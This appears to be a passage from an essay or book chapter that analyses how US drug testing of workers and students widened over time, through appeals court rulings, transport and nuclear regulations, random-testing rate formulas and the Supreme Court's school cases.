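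Judge Laurence Silberman agreed about the clearances but would have let the department test its drug prosecutors straight away. He thought Scalia had been partly right about symbolism in the customs case, but he saw it as a reason to uphold the tests, whereas Scalia had seen it as a reason to strike them down. Silberman compared the campaign against drugs to a war, in which one disloyal soldier can damage a whole nation's morale, and argued that the discovery of a single drug-using "drug warrior" would do similar harm. On his reading, the government could probably test everyone in the department's Criminal Division. He saw no principled line between a lawyer who spends 5 per cent of his time on drug cases and one who spends 50 per cent. Wald admitted that her own standard, "substantial" responsibility for such cases, was imprecise, but thought the Supreme Court's method of weighing each case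 left her no choice.

### Pilots, counsellors and laboratory staff

Two months after the Justice Department case, the court had to decide which groups on the Army's list could be tested. The easy ones were some 2,800 civilians who flew, serviced or directed aircraft and about 3,700 guards and police. The unions objected that an Army guard's work was mostly dull and that guards seldom had reason to shoot. Judge David Sentelle replied that the guards still carried deadly weapons, and that some worked at sites with nuclear reactors or chemical agents.

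The unions had a better argument about the type of test. They had persuaded a district judge that trained supervisors and a computerised test of manual dexterity, which was an impairment test, would intrude less than urine tests and better identify people unfit for work. Sentelle conceded that a urine test is "a blunt instrument" by comparison. But he thought a rule requiring proof of impairment at work would forbid urine tests altogether, and the Supreme Court had just approved them. This leaves a large gap in the nexus requirement, because the government has to connect the job to a danger but doesn't have to show that the workers who fail the test are the dangerous ones.

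Sentelle then approved tests for the Army's drug counsellors, whose work puts nobody at risk of sudden death. He reasoned that counsellors who use drugs may be "unsympathetic to their mission", a phrase from the customs decision, but admitted that the consequences would be less extreme than at the border. He added that some of their clients were pilots and guards who might return to critical work. That gives counselling some connection with safety, but a counsellor's influence builds up over weeks, and many other people have a chance to notice a client who is still using drugs.

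The court held that the Army could not test the staff who analysed the urine samples, because a laboratory error would not cause direct or irreparable harm. Sentelle accepted that a technician who used drugs might be open to bribes, but said the same was true of a prosecutor in a price-fixing case, whom the government could not test either. The labels on the samples also carried a number and initials instead of a name, so a corrupt technician would have trouble finding the right one. Still, treating the counsellor, whom the Army could test, as the greater danger is odd, because an impaired pilot may keep flying if a technician lets a positive sample through. The two results make sense only if loyalty to the campaign against drugs counts separately from safety, as it had for the customs officers who intercepted drugs.

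The Army had also listed people in its chemical and nuclear programme, including secretaries and animal caretakers. One secretary swore that she had used her protective equipment only in training. The D.C. Circuit sent this group's case back to the district judge to find out what their jobs involved, much as the Supreme Court had done with the customs messengers. The testing programme as a whole lasted, and in 1998 Congress told the Defense Department to continue testing civilians in sensitive positions (the provision is reproduced by Casemine).

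### From top secret to secret

In 1990 the court considered the cases of employees in the Executive Office of the President who held secret clearances, one level below top secret. The government classifies a document as top secret if its release could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and as secret if the damage would be "serious". Silberman, now writing for the majority, could not see how the constitutional outcome could depend on this difference. The court let the government drug-test holders of secret clearances without considering how often they saw secret papers or how closely anyone supervised them.

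Judge Harry Edwards dissented. He argued that Silberman's reasoning applied equally to a third level, confidential, which covers information whose release would cause plain "damage", and that it might even apply to unclassified information the government considered important. Edwards thought the top secret exception was already hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's insistence on weighing each case, and that the court should at least not enlarge it. The third judge, Abner Mikva, voted with Silberman but wrote separately to say he would go no further than secret clearances.

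This is about as clear an example of one decision leading to the next as the drug-testing cases offer. Before the Justice Department ruling, a district judge had blocked the tests for both levels of clearance. He lifted the ban on testing people with top secret clearances because of that ruling, and the appeals court then relied on it to lift the rest. This is the mechanism Rizzo and Whitman describe, in which each new case is too close to the last for anyone to defend a line between them. It is less certain that the result was a slide in the sense that matters, because blackmail is a risk at both levels, and anyone who accepts that reason for testing the first group has some reason to test the second.

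### Economists with building passes

The link between job and danger was weakest in the D.C. Circuit's *Stigile v. Clinton* (1997). Arthur Stigile and Ellen Balis were economists at the Office of Management and Budget. They worked elsewhere but held permanent passes to the Old Executive Office Building, which stands next to the White House and inside its security fence. The vice president had his office there and the president often visited. The budget office at first gave drug tests only to people hired after 1992, but in 1995 it extended them to everyone with a pass. The pass was the only criterion for testing that Stigile and Balis met.

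The government feared that a drug user with a pass might attack the president, let an attacker in or report on the president's movements. The economists answered that these risks had nothing to do with their work. In every earlier case in which the Supreme Court or the D.C. Circuit had upheld tests for federal employees, they said, the feared harm had come from the way people did their jobs. Sentelle accepted this description of the cases but not the economists' conclusion. He wrote that the necessary connection was between the risk that a drug-using employee poses and the harm that the government wants to prevent. An economist who used drugs could be blackmailed into helping an assassin, and he thought this possibility was enough to justify the tests, given how much was at stake.

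Sentelle called the danger immediate, which is hard to accept on Wald's definition. Someone would have to discover that the economist used drugs and threaten to reveal it, and the economist would have to help with a murder rather than call the police. An attacker whom the economist let in would still face a background check, a metal detector and the president's bodyguards. People could prevent the harm at each stage. A Treasury review in 1995 had found that none of the deadly or life-threatening attacks on presidents took place in the White House complex, and fewer than 1 per cent of the budget office's tests since 1987 were positive.

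There is a reasonable argument for testing these workers anyway, since the murder of a president would do so much damage that even a tiny reduction in the risk could justify some urine tests. Airport searches rest on the same kind of calculation. But if a large enough harm can make up for almost any weakness in the link, the nexus requirement no longer limits testing much in the cases where officials will be most eager to test.

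The economists also complained that interns, reporters and contractors could enter the building without a drug test. The D.C. Circuit replied that interns and other visitors had only temporary access, and that the government did not have to deal with every part of a problem at once. As in the New Jersey prison case, the equal-treatment argument did not change who had to take a test.

Judge Judith Rogers agreed with the result but tried to limit its reach. She stressed that this was the only building inside the security perimeter apart from the White House, and that the theory about blackmail was "not infinitely elastic". She also quoted a warning from Wald, who had dissented in 1994 when the court let the Customs Service test people with access to the database the agency used to choose ships to search. Wald had complained that the court kept moving further from the Supreme Court's rulings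 because each time "only a minuscule extra step was needed". Rogers quoted this to explain why the outcome was predictable, although by agreeing with the result she supported another such step.

### Twenty-eight residential centres

Fifteen years later, in the D.C. Circuit's *National Federation of Federal Employees-IAM v. Vilsack* (2012), Rogers wrote the opinion that came closest to reversing the trend. The Forest Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, planned to drug-test everyone who worked at its 28 residential centres for the Job Corps, including the cooks and file clerks. The Job Corps is a federal programme that teaches trades to disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, and most of the centres were in remote places.

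The plan had grown in stages. In 1988 the Department of Agriculture singled out only the centres' nurses for testing, while transport rules covered staff who needed a commercial driving licence. In 1995 a Senate committee reported a drug problem among Job Corps students. The Labor Department, which oversees the Job Corps, responded with a zero-tolerance policy for students and told staff to support it, but did not order random tests for staff. The next year the Department of Agriculture designated every job at its own centres for testing. The union objected, and the department did not carry out the plan. It designated the jobs again in 2003, but still did not act. In 2010 a manager told the centres to "come into compliance" with the rule, and gave no reason except that they had not been complying with it.

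The department argued that every employee saw students each day, might have to give first aid or drive a student to hospital, and helped to enforce zero tolerance. Rogers compared this claim with the work employees did. Purchasing agents swore that they had never resuscitated a student and had rarely if ever driven one, and some employees did not need a driving licence. Some of the staff certainly had the duties the department described, but the department attributed them to everyone.

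The evidence of a drug problem was just as weak. About 26 per cent of new students had tested positive in 2004 and 2005, but the department had no comparable figure for staff. It could point to eight employees disciplined over drugs in "recent years", out of a workforce of several thousand. It also could not show that drug use by staff had made zero tolerance harder to enforce during the 14 years the wider testing rule went unused. Rogers called the programme "a solution in search of a problem". The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against testing all the staff.

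Rogers did not quite adopt Scalia's old demand for evidence, because the Supreme Court had since said that a documented drug problem is helpful but not always necessary. In effect, the more plainly dangerous the job, the less proof of drug use the government needs, so it would need little to test a train driver and a good deal to test a purchasing agent.

The department also argued that people who take drugs in their free time may become addicted or buy and sell drugs at work. The same court had rejected this argument in 1990 in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Yeutter*, another case against the Department of Agriculture. As Rogers recounted, the court there approved random tests for drivers but would not let the department test other employees for off-duty drug use, even on suspicion, because the department had too little evidence that such use affected their work. The category of job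 mattered a great deal, since the court had already allowed the Army to test its pilots, without any suspicion, for traces of drugs they might have taken on holiday.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the Supreme Court in 2018, dissented, writing that in the programme's circumstances "it would seem negligent not to test". He considered the programme narrow because it covered only residential schools for young people at risk, many of whom had used drugs before. For some of them, he wrote, the schools were a last chance. In his view, employees were among the few people who could bring drugs into these isolated schools, and even a handful of drug users on the staff could do serious damage. He thought it naive to infer from eight known cases that drug use was rare, because an employer that doesn't test people will often fail to notice it. He weighed these concerns against the burden on the staff,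 who would give a urine sample in private, to be analysed only for drugs. Other appeals courts had already let public employers test teachers and prison officers.

Kavanaugh's point about smuggling is stronger than the majority allowed, because it does not depend on an employee's duties. A purchasing agent who never speaks to a student can bring in drugs as easily as a counsellor can. But a urine test would not catch a dealer who takes no drugs. Kavanaugh was also right that eight cases prove little either way, but the department could have learned more from the random tests it already gave nurses and licensed drivers at the centres. If many had come back positive, it could have told the court. The programme was also narrow only in its choice of schools, and made no distinctions among the staff who worked there.

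### Prison chaplains and backhoe drivers

Other appeals courts had been more favourable to employers. In 1999, Michigan adopted random drug and alcohol tests for state workers in several categories, including anyone with regular unsupervised access to prisoners. Of the about 20,000 state employees whom the United Auto Workers represented, 2,855 fell into these categories. They included prison chaplains, dieticians and general office assistants as well as parole officers and nurses. The Sixth Circuit upheld the tests for all of them in *International Union v. Winters* (2004).

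The state had no evidence of a drug problem among these workers, and the judges did not require any. They saw little sense in waiting until employees started using drugs before trying to deter them. About 80 per cent of the prisoners had a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and an employee who used drugs might smuggle some in or give in to pressure to help someone else do so. Kavanaugh later made a similar argument about the Job Corps, but it is more persuasive in a prison, where drugs can lead to violence. The argument still has little to do with a momentary lapse. A chaplain who carries drugs through the gate does so deliberately, and guards can search him.

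The Michigan ruling is weaker evidence of a slippery slope than it looks, because the union had conceded that each of the 2,855 jobs involved at least some of the listed duties. It therefore could not argue that a particular office assistant hardly ever met a prisoner, and arguments of that kind won the Job Corps case. The judges also noted that the state tested only 15 per cent of the group each year, so an employee could expect a test about once in seven years.

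The city of Marion, Indiana, widened its definition of "safety-sensitive" work after testing a worker the old definition did not cover. Lobelle (2007), in *Krieg v. Seybold*, describes Robert Krieg, who drove dump trucks, a front-end loader and a backhoe for the city's streets department. The city's rules allowed random drug tests of safety-sensitive employees, but Krieg did not meet the definition, partly because he had no commercial driving licence. The city tested him anyway in 2002, found marijuana, and later admitted that it should not have tested him. In 2004 it changed the definition to cover "any duty related to the safe operation of City equipment". It then ordered the whole department to take a test at once. Krieg refused and lost his job.

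The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Indiana, sided with the city. The decision is easy to defend as it applies to Krieg. A man driving a loader among pedestrians can kill someone in a second, before anyone could step in. The possible death toll is much smaller than in a train crash, but the Supreme Court had already accepted a smaller toll when it approved tests for armed customs officers. The new definition is harder to defend, because it seems to include a gardener with a city lawnmower. The judges based their decision on the machines Krieg drove, so they did not have to decide whether the city could test the gardener.

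Lobelle, then a law student, objected that the court never asked whether the city could have relied on suspicion instead. Krieg worked with other people, who might have noticed if he arrived unfit to drive. She warned that calling a job like his safety-sensitive would leave little manual work outside the exception. The court's reasoning about privacy seems more worrying. The judges held that Krieg could expect less privacy because he had taken a drug test before, although that was the test the city had no right to give him. The D.C. Circuit had used a milder version of this argument when it treated Army guards' background checks and medical examinations as reasons they could hardly object to a urine test. Reasoning of this kind lets each check help justify another, even if nobody has found a new danger.

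The widest programme was in Florida, where Governor Rick Scott ordered random drug tests in 2011 for about 85,000 employees of the agencies under his control. A public employees' union sued. In *AFSCME v. Scott* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Florida, ruled that the governor could not test all of them simply because they worked for the state. It also thought the district judge had gone too far by blocking the order for the whole workforce, since some of the employees plainly did dangerous work. The court sent the case back and required the state to justify the tests for each category of job.

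## Transport and nuclear workers: testing widened by regulation

In transport, Congress and the safety regulators made most of the decisions about how far testing could spread, usually by adding jobs to a list, whereas judges decided this for federal office workers. The railway list of 1985 covered people whose working hours the law already limited for safety, mainly train crews, signal staff and dispatchers. By 2022 the railway rules covered about 165,000 workers, including some 45,000 who maintained track and 19,000 who inspected rolling stock, according to estimates in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal. Adding these two groups to the old list had made the total more than 60 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

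The evidence behind the first list was mostly about alcohol. The National Research Council's *The Legal Environment of Drug Testing* (1994) called the accident data weak support for the rules and noted that almost all the "drug-related" accidents involved alcohol. The regulator, and later the Supreme Court, treated alcohol and drugs as one problem, so evidence of drunkenness among railway workers helped to justify urine tests for cannabis.

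The 1985 rules relied on tests after accidents, on suspicion and before hiring. A rule of 21 November 1988 introduced random drug tests, and the aviation regulator and the Coast Guard published their own drug-testing rules the same day. The Supreme Court decided *Skinner* four months later, so that ruling cannot have prompted random testing, although it made the new rules easier to defend.

Congress then made testing compulsory across most of the industry. Dale (2002), in *Governmental Drug Testing Programs*, lists truckers, airline staff, railway employees and mass transit workers among those covered by the Omnibus Transportation Employee Testing Act of 1991. The Act provided for tests before hiring, on suspicion, at random, after accidents and at regular intervals, and it added alcohol testing. Random alcohol tests began on the railways under a 1994 rule. Each transport agency kept its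 own list of safety-sensitive jobs, so it could widen testing without going back to Congress.

### Track workers

For two decades, the railway rules required track workers to be tested only if they had died in an accident. On 9 January 2007, a passenger train hit a maintenance vehicle near Woburn, Massachusetts, killing two track workers and seriously injuring two more. The foreman had not fitted a device that would have given the crew extra signal protection, and tests indicated that he had probably used marijuana within three hours of his death. The dispatcher had also failed to keep a signal block in place.

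The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not write the rules, then looked at ten years of post-mortem tests. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Control of Alcohol and Drug Use* (2014) reports that 5 of 26 dead track workers (19 per cent) tested positive, compared with 6.6 per cent of already covered employees tested after accidents. The Board attributed the difference to random testing, which covered employees faced and track workers did not. It recommended testing everyone in a much longer list of safety jobs, including mechanics, trainers and supervisors. Congress ordered tests for track workers in October 2008.

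These figures are suggestive, but the sample is tiny, and two fewer positives would have brought the rate down to 12 per cent. The comparison is also uneven, because all the track workers had died, some perhaps because they were impaired. The regulator's own data give another reason to doubt the Board's explanation that the track workers did worse because they were not randomly tested. Between 1997 and 2010 the regulator tested 14 dead employees who were neither track workers nor on the original list. They had not been subject to its random tests either, yet only one was positive, about 7 per cent. If the Board were right, this group should probably have done worse too, though 14 people are too few to settle the matter.

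The Federal Railroad Administration first proposed a fairly narrow definition of track work. It left out people who swept station platforms or painted the base of a bridge, and the agency rejected an existing definition of "roadway worker" as too broad for drug testing. Railways and a transit agency replied that they already used the roadway definition for other safety rules and did not want to keep two lists. The final rule, *Control of Alcohol and Drug Use* (2016), adopted the broader definition, partly to spare companies the work of sorting people into as many as three categories. As Volokh's account would lead us to expect, some workers came under the rule because it was administratively simpler to include them.

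The railways also asked for two years to prepare and got one. The rail unions complained that the proposed definition was both too wide and too narrow. The regulator refused the Safety Board's longer list, saying it had no data suggesting that the work of testers, trainers and mechanics was sensitive enough to justify drug tests.

Most track work fits the original reason for testing, since a badly repaired rail can derail a train and a careless lookout can get a whole crew killed. The regulator also relied on a different reason, the danger to the track workers themselves. A rule that protects workers from their own mistakes could also cover roofers and loggers, who seldom endanger the public.

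### Mechanics and the last look

In 2018, two years after the regulator said it had no data to justify testing mechanics, Congress passed a law on the opioid crisis that ordered the regulator to test them. The main railway association petitioned for the change that same year. But Congress let the regulator decide which mechanical work counted.

Employers wanted the widest version of the testing proposal. The freight railways asked for tests of everyone in their mechanical departments, including those who fuel and clean locomotives, because these workers could be hurt around moving equipment. The transit association wanted to include repairers, since a later inspection might miss a bad repair. Rail unions did not comment on the proposal.

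The regulator chose only employees who carry out federally required tests and inspections. These workers take what it called the "last look" at a train before it runs, so nobody else is likely to catch their mistakes. It replied to the freight railways that its drug rules were not meant to protect employees from injury, although it had cited the danger to track workers as an argument in 2014. It also argued for a short list because random testing works by making people think they may be next, and each test of a locomotive cleaner could have gone to an inspector instead.

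The Constitution also limited who could be tested. In 1989 a federal judge blocked the Coast Guard's random tests because they covered cooks and mess staff as well as people who navigated ships. The Coast Guard did not appeal, and in 1991 it limited the tests to crew whose work directly affected the safety of the vessel or of passengers in an emergency. More than thirty years later, without facing a new lawsuit, the railway regulator cited this case as a reason to leave out cleaners and parts clerks.

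The last-look rule follows the original danger more closely than the definition of track workers does, but the official estimate of its benefits goes beyond that danger. For track workers, the regulator had counted almost only the accidents that testing would prevent, worth about $115 million over twenty years. For mechanical workers, it took 17,036 years of work by employees with a drug or alcohol problem and multiplied that figure by $3,200, its estimate of what such an employee costs an employer each year. The $3,200 includes accidents, but also absence, illness, low morale and lost productivity. By this method, testing might also look worthwhile for employees whose work poses no such danger, such as accounts staff.

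Later test results gave some support to the rule covering mechanical workers. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Drug and Alcohol Testing* (2026) reports that more than 1 per cent of these workers' random drug tests were positive in both 2023 and 2024, while the rates for train crews and track workers stayed below 1 per cent. The regulator had no such figures in 2016 because it was not testing mechanical workers. The results show that some of them use drugs, but not that this has caused an accident.

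### Aircraft repairs at any tier

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) widened testing without instruction from Congress and denied that it was doing so. Its 1988 rule covered eight kinds of work, including flying, dispatching and maintenance, whether people did it "directly or by contract". Airlines often send repairs to outside firms, which may send some of the work, such as plating a metal part, to smaller firms. From 1989 until the mid-1990s, FAA officials told companies that these subcontractors needed no tests unless they took responsibility for declaring a part fit to fly.

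In 2002 the FAA proposed adding the words "including by subcontract at any tier", calling this a clarification. After many complaints it set the change aside in 2004, asked for comments again, and adopted it in January 2006. The FAA's *Antidrug and Alcohol Misuse Prevention Programs* (2006) reports that about 25 of 35 commenters in the second round opposed the change. Supporters included the manufacturer United Technologies, the Teamsters and a mechanics' union. Opponents said the agency had no accidents to point to and that inspectors would catch a subcontractor's mistakes.

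The FAA answered that maintenance workers accounted for almost half of the 30,192 positive drug tests in the first 11 years of testing, and that it should not wait for someone to die. But that share is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tests maintenance workers took. The figures also covered only workers who already faced tests, and did not measure drug use at the small firms in dispute. Most of the maintenance positives came from job applicants. The claim that nothing had changed is also hard to reconcile with the agency's own economic study, in which it estimated that about 300 uncertificated firms would have to set up testing programmes, affecting some 5,000 workers in 2006.

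The repair stations' trade association sued, and in 2007 the D.C. Circuit upheld the substance of the rule in *Aeronautical Repair Station Association, Inc. et al. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Henderson, 2007). The 1991 Act ordered tests for airline crew, contract security screeners and "other air carrier employees" in safety-sensitive work. Judge Karen Henderson, writing for the majority, reasoned that the word "other" implied that Congress saw the contract screeners as airline employees too, so the phrase could cover contractors and then subcontractors. Under the doctrine of the time, known as *Chevron*, she had to find only that the agency's reading of an ambiguous law was reasonable, not that it was the best one. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so an agency that tried to extend a rule this way now would have a harder case.

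The association had offered a limiting principle. It accepted tests at repair stations that hold an FAA certificate, because those firms choose to enter a closely supervised industry and decide whether aircraft parts are airworthy. An uncertificated plating shop does neither, and a certificated station must check the shop's work before the part goes back on an aircraft. Henderson thought the distinction might well be valid but found nothing in the Act that required the agency to adopt it.

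Judge Sentelle dissented in *Aeronautical Repair Station Ass'n v. Federal Aviation Administration*, arguing that the Act did not authorise testing at any tier. He was not hostile to testing itself, having written the opinions that allowed tests for Army drug counsellors and for economists with White House passes. The judges did agree with the association that the FAA had wrongly dismissed the cost to small businesses. The agency published a new finding on that cost in 2011, and the testing rule remained in force.

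The aviation and railway regulators belong to the same department, but they disagreed about whether to test people whose work someone else will inspect. The railway agency exempted repairers because an inspector makes the final check. The aviation agency required testing at the plating shop because one failure in the chain might cause a crash. There is a case for treating aircraft more strictly, since a flaw inside a part can escape inspection and a plane cannot stop in mid-flight. Still, a subcontractor's drug use is a less direct danger than a pilot's, and the FAA gave no evidence that subcontractors' drug use had caused harm.

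The rule doesn't cover making, selling or distributing parts, because none of these counts as maintenance. So many manufacturers were unsure whether it applied to them that the FAA delayed the compliance date. This limit reflects the legal definition of maintenance more than the danger involved, since a badly made new part can bring down an aircraft just as a badly repaired old one can.

The next extension covered repair stations abroad, which the rules had long exempted. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to propose tests for workers at these stations who do safety-sensitive maintenance on US airliners. The agency finished the rule in December 2024 and gave the stations about three years to comply. Critics argued that random tests would break privacy or employment law in some countries, so the agency allowed waivers and the recognition of equivalent foreign programmes. Passengers face the same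 risk wherever a mechanic services their plane, so this extension applies the original safety reason consistently. But the agency had little direct evidence of drug use at the foreign stations.

### More drugs and closer observation

The tests also changed as the lists grew. In 2013 the railway regulator began routine post-accident tests for some substances that are not controlled drugs, and in 2018 transport tests began to cover several opioid painkillers. Safety could justify both changes, since a legal medicine can make a driver as drowsy as an illegal drug can. The 2016 railway rule also ended small railways' exemption from testing workers on suspicion and before hiring. But it raised the amount of damage that triggers a post-accident test, so a few minor accidents no longer led to one.

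The next change, direct observation, was more intrusive. The rules upheld in *Skinner* had not required anyone to watch workers urinate. But people were buying clean urine and false genitals to cheat the tests, and in 2008 the Transportation Department required direct observation for employees returning to safety-sensitive work after failing or refusing a test. These employees had to adjust their clothing to show that they were not wearing a device, then urinate in front of an observer of the same sex. BNSF Railway and several unions challenged the rule, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *BNSF Railway v. Department of Transportation* (2009).

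Evasion had led to stricter enforcement, which is one of the routes Volokh describes. The department made observation compulsory for people with a recorded violation, who had given their employers an individual reason for suspicion, but not for everyone who took a random test. Being observed is an indignity, but this limit makes the rule easier to defend.

### Past use and present impairment

Transport rules treat alcohol and drugs differently. An alcohol test measures roughly how much alcohol is in a person's body at the time, and a truck driver breaks the rules at a blood alcohol level of 0.04 per cent. A urine test for marijuana does not measure how much of the drug is in the body at the time. Congress wrote this difference into the 1991 Act, which required the aviation regulator to test for the "use" of a controlled substance in violation of the law, without requiring proof that the drug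 had affected the worker on duty.

The evidence was better in the Woburn case, where investigators could estimate when the foreman had last used marijuana and concluded that it had probably impaired him measurably. Timing is a harder problem with mechanical inspectors because, as the railways pointed out, an inspector may have approved a train long before it crashes. The regulator kept its usual limits, under which drug testing should take place within four hours of an accident and no later than 24, but even a prompt test cannot show whether someone was fit to work two days earlier.

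The gap has grown more awkward as states have legalised marijuana. The Transportation Department has long told the doctors who review test results not to accept a state's permission, medical or recreational, as an excuse for a positive test. A train driver can lose safety-sensitive work for using marijuana on a day off in a state where it is legal. When members of the public raised legalisation during the rulemaking on mechanical workers, the regulator treated it as outside the scope of the rule. In 2023 the department approved saliva tests, although employers had to wait for certified laboratories before using them. These tests generally detect more recent use than urine tests do, which narrows the gap, but they still do not measure whether someone can drive a train.

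Nuclear regulation also moved closer to addressing impairment, in this case by limiting working hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US power reactors, adopted drug and alcohol testing in 1989 for workers with unescorted access to the protected parts of a plant. In 2008 it added limits on fatigue to its fitness-for-duty rules, partly out of concern about guards' heavy overtime after the attacks of September 2001. Control-room operators, guards and certain maintenance workers may generally work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. Plant operators found the accompanying rules on days off too rigid, and in 2011 the Commission offered them an alternative based on average weekly hours.

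The fatigue rules are an expansion, but they serve the original reason for testing better than many drug tests do, because they cover exhausted workers who would pass a urine test. They also put much of the burden on employers, who have to draw up safer rotas, and they don't reveal what guards do off duty.

### Testing rates that rise and fall

Regulators also decide how often random tests take place, and the rules include a way to reduce testing. Each agency sets a minimum number of tests each year as a percentage of the workers covered. At 50 per cent, a worker can expect a test about once every two years, and at 25 per cent about once every four.

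The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) sets the random drug-testing rate for truck and bus drivers based on a survey of employers. If fewer than 1 per cent of random tests are positive for two years running, the agency may cut the rate from 50 to 25 per cent. If the figure reaches 1 per cent in any year, the agency must put the rate back up. The agency lowered the rate to 25 per cent for 2016, after positive tests had stayed below 1 per cent in 2011, 2012 and 2013 (FMCSA, 2016).

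The testing rate went back up to 50 per cent four years later, in January 2020. The FMCSA's *Annual Random Controlled Substances Testing Percentage Rate for Calendar Year 2020* (2019) reports that positive tests had risen from an estimated 0.7 per cent in 2016 to 0.8 per cent in 2017 and 1.0 per cent in 2018. The survey's margin of error ran from 0.9 to 1.1 per cent, so the true figure may have been just under the threshold for an increase. With about 4.2 million licensed drivers, the higher rate meant roughly 2.1 million tests a year instead of 1.05 million, at an extra cost of $50 million to $70 million. The rate has stayed at 50 per cent since then, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *2026 DOT Random Testing Rates Notice* (2026).

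The railways use a similar system for each group of workers. Testing rates for track workers started at 50 per cent for drugs and 25 per cent for alcohol, and by 2026 had fallen to 25 and 10 per cent. Mechanical workers started at the same rates. Their alcohol testing rate fell to 10 per cent for 2026 because violations were below 0.5 per cent, but their drug testing rate stayed at 50 per cent.

This does limit the amount of testing, and it responds to evidence, as Scalia wanted testing programmes to do. But the formula favours more tests, since one bad year forces an increase while two good years only permit a cut. It also counts positive tests rather than accidents, so if more drivers smoke legal marijuana on their days off, the government may have to double the number of tests even if the roads become no more dangerous.

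The formula also never takes a job off the list. The share of random drug tests that came back positive among all railway workers fell from 0.94 per cent in 2004 to 0.51 per cent in 2020. The regulator makes companies remove people from the random pool if they do safety-sensitive work less than once a quarter, but a low positive rate does not exempt anyone else from testing.

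## Students, political candidates and welfare applicants

Transport regulators mostly extended drug testing to workers who could plausibly contribute to a crash, but schools and state governments also tested people who posed no particular danger to the public. Between 1995 and 2002 the Supreme Court approved two of these programmes, both for schoolchildren, and rejected two, one for political candidates and one for pregnant hospital patients.

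### Student athletes in Vernonia

In the late 1980s, teachers in Vernonia, a small logging town in Oregon, noticed a sharp rise in drug use. They were soon sending more than twice as many pupils for discipline as in the early 1980s. A judge later found that athletes led the local drug culture. The football and wrestling coach blamed drugs for a wrestler's severe chest injury and for mistakes by football players. The school district tried special classes, visiting speakers and a sniffer dog, but the problem persisted. It then held a public meeting, where every parent who came supported testing the athletes.

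Testing began in autumn 1989. All athletes gave a urine sample at the start of their season, and each week the school drew the names of 10 per cent of them for another test. Boys stood at a urinal with a monitor 12 to 15 feet behind them, and girls used a closed stall while a monitor listened outside. Athletes with a confirmed positive result could either join a six-week assistance programme with weekly tests or miss the rest of that season and the next. The school did not give the results to the police. When James Acton, a seventh-grader, signed up for football in 1991, he and his parents refused to consent, so the school would not let him play.

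In *Vernonia School District 47J v. Acton* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the school. Scalia wrote the majority opinion, although he had voted against the customs tests six years earlier. This was fairly consistent, because the Customs Service had shown neither drug use nor harm, while Vernonia had some evidence of both. He also called the town's troubles a greater crisis than the one behind the railway rules, which is true only of how common drug use was. The railway regulator had linked alcohol and drugs to 42 deaths, while Vernonia could cite one injured wrestler.

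Scalia relied partly on the danger that athletes on drugs could hurt the people they play with, but he gave most weight to the state's authority as "guardian and tutor of children entrusted to its care". He observed that schools already require vaccinations and check pupils' eyesight, and that athletes undress together in locker rooms and have to pass a medical examination. He compared athletes to adults who choose to work in a closely regulated industry. Kennedy had used the same idea for railway workers, but had justified testing them mainly by the danger to other people.

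Scalia also made the balancing test easier to pass. In 1989, Kennedy had described the government's interests as "compelling". Scalia wrote that this word sets no fixed minimum, and that an interest only has to be important enough to justify the particular search. Since he considered the invasion of the athletes' privacy negligible, another school could presumably justify similar testing with a weaker reason than Vernonia's.

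He ended by warning against assuming that suspicionless testing would "readily pass constitutional muster in other contexts". But the limit he offered was custody, which distinguishes schoolchildren from adults but not athletes from other pupils. Ginsburg, who voted with him, noticed this gap and wrote separately that she understood the Court to have left open whether a school could test everyone. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, pointing out that about 18 million pupils were in grades 7 to 12 and that the ruling exposed the millions who played school sports to tests, though most had given no reason for suspicion. She also found almost no evidence of a drug problem at the grade school James attended.

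Scalia cited both 1989 rulings, but school testing predated them. A federal appeals court had allowed tests for student athletes in Indiana in 1988. *Vernonia* seems to have encouraged other schools to test. Walsh (1997) reported in *Ruling Could Put Brakes On School Drug Testing, Some Law Experts Say* that a growing number of districts had since started testing athletes, and that some tested pupils in all extracurricular activities.

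### From athletes to choir singers

Tecumseh, a rural community in Oklahoma, adopted one of these wider programmes in 1998. It tested pupils who took part in any competitive activity, including the choir, the marching band, the academic team and the Future Farmers of America. Lindsay Earls, who belonged to the show choir, the band and the academic team, sued with her parents and another pupil.

The school district had much less evidence of a drug problem than Vernonia. Teachers had seen a few pupils who seemed to be on drugs and had heard others talk about using them. A dog had found marijuana cigarettes near the school car park, and police had once found drugs or drug equipment in a car driven by a member of the Future Farmers. Yet in several applications for federal money, the district had said that illegal drugs were present in its schools but not a major problem. An appeals court ruled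 against the district for failing to show a drug problem among the pupils it wanted to test.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Board of Education v. Earls* (2002). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, refused to say how much drug use a school must find before it may test. He also wrote that *Vernonia* had depended mainly on the school's custody of children, and that the features that set athletes apart, communal undressing and the finding that they led the drug culture, had not been essential. This fits Volokh's account of precedent, in which later judges approve of what an earlier ruling permitted but find its limit arbitrary.

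Earls argued that testing pupils who play no sport does nothing for safety. Thomas replied that drugs threaten the health of all children and can kill them by overdose. This shifted the justification for testing from other people's safety to that of the pupils being tested. Ginsburg objected in dissent that the railway and customs tests protected other people's lives, whereas every drug user runs some risk to their own health. She was unimpressed by the school district's attempts to identify dangers to others, such as heavy band instruments and 1,500-pound farm animals.

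She also thought the district had chosen the wrong pupils to test. In one study, tenth-graders who spent no time on school activities were 49 per cent more likely to have used drugs than those who spent one to four hours a week on them. The district was therefore testing the pupils who needed it least, and the tests might lead drug users to leave activities that could have helped them.

The same nine justices decided both school cases, and only Ginsburg moved from the majority to the dissent. Rizzo and Whitman worry most about promises that bind nobody because other people will make the later decision. But five justices who had joined the warning in 1995, including Scalia, who wrote it, later approved the wider programme. They may not have thought they were breaking a promise, since the warning included no promise to stop at athletes.

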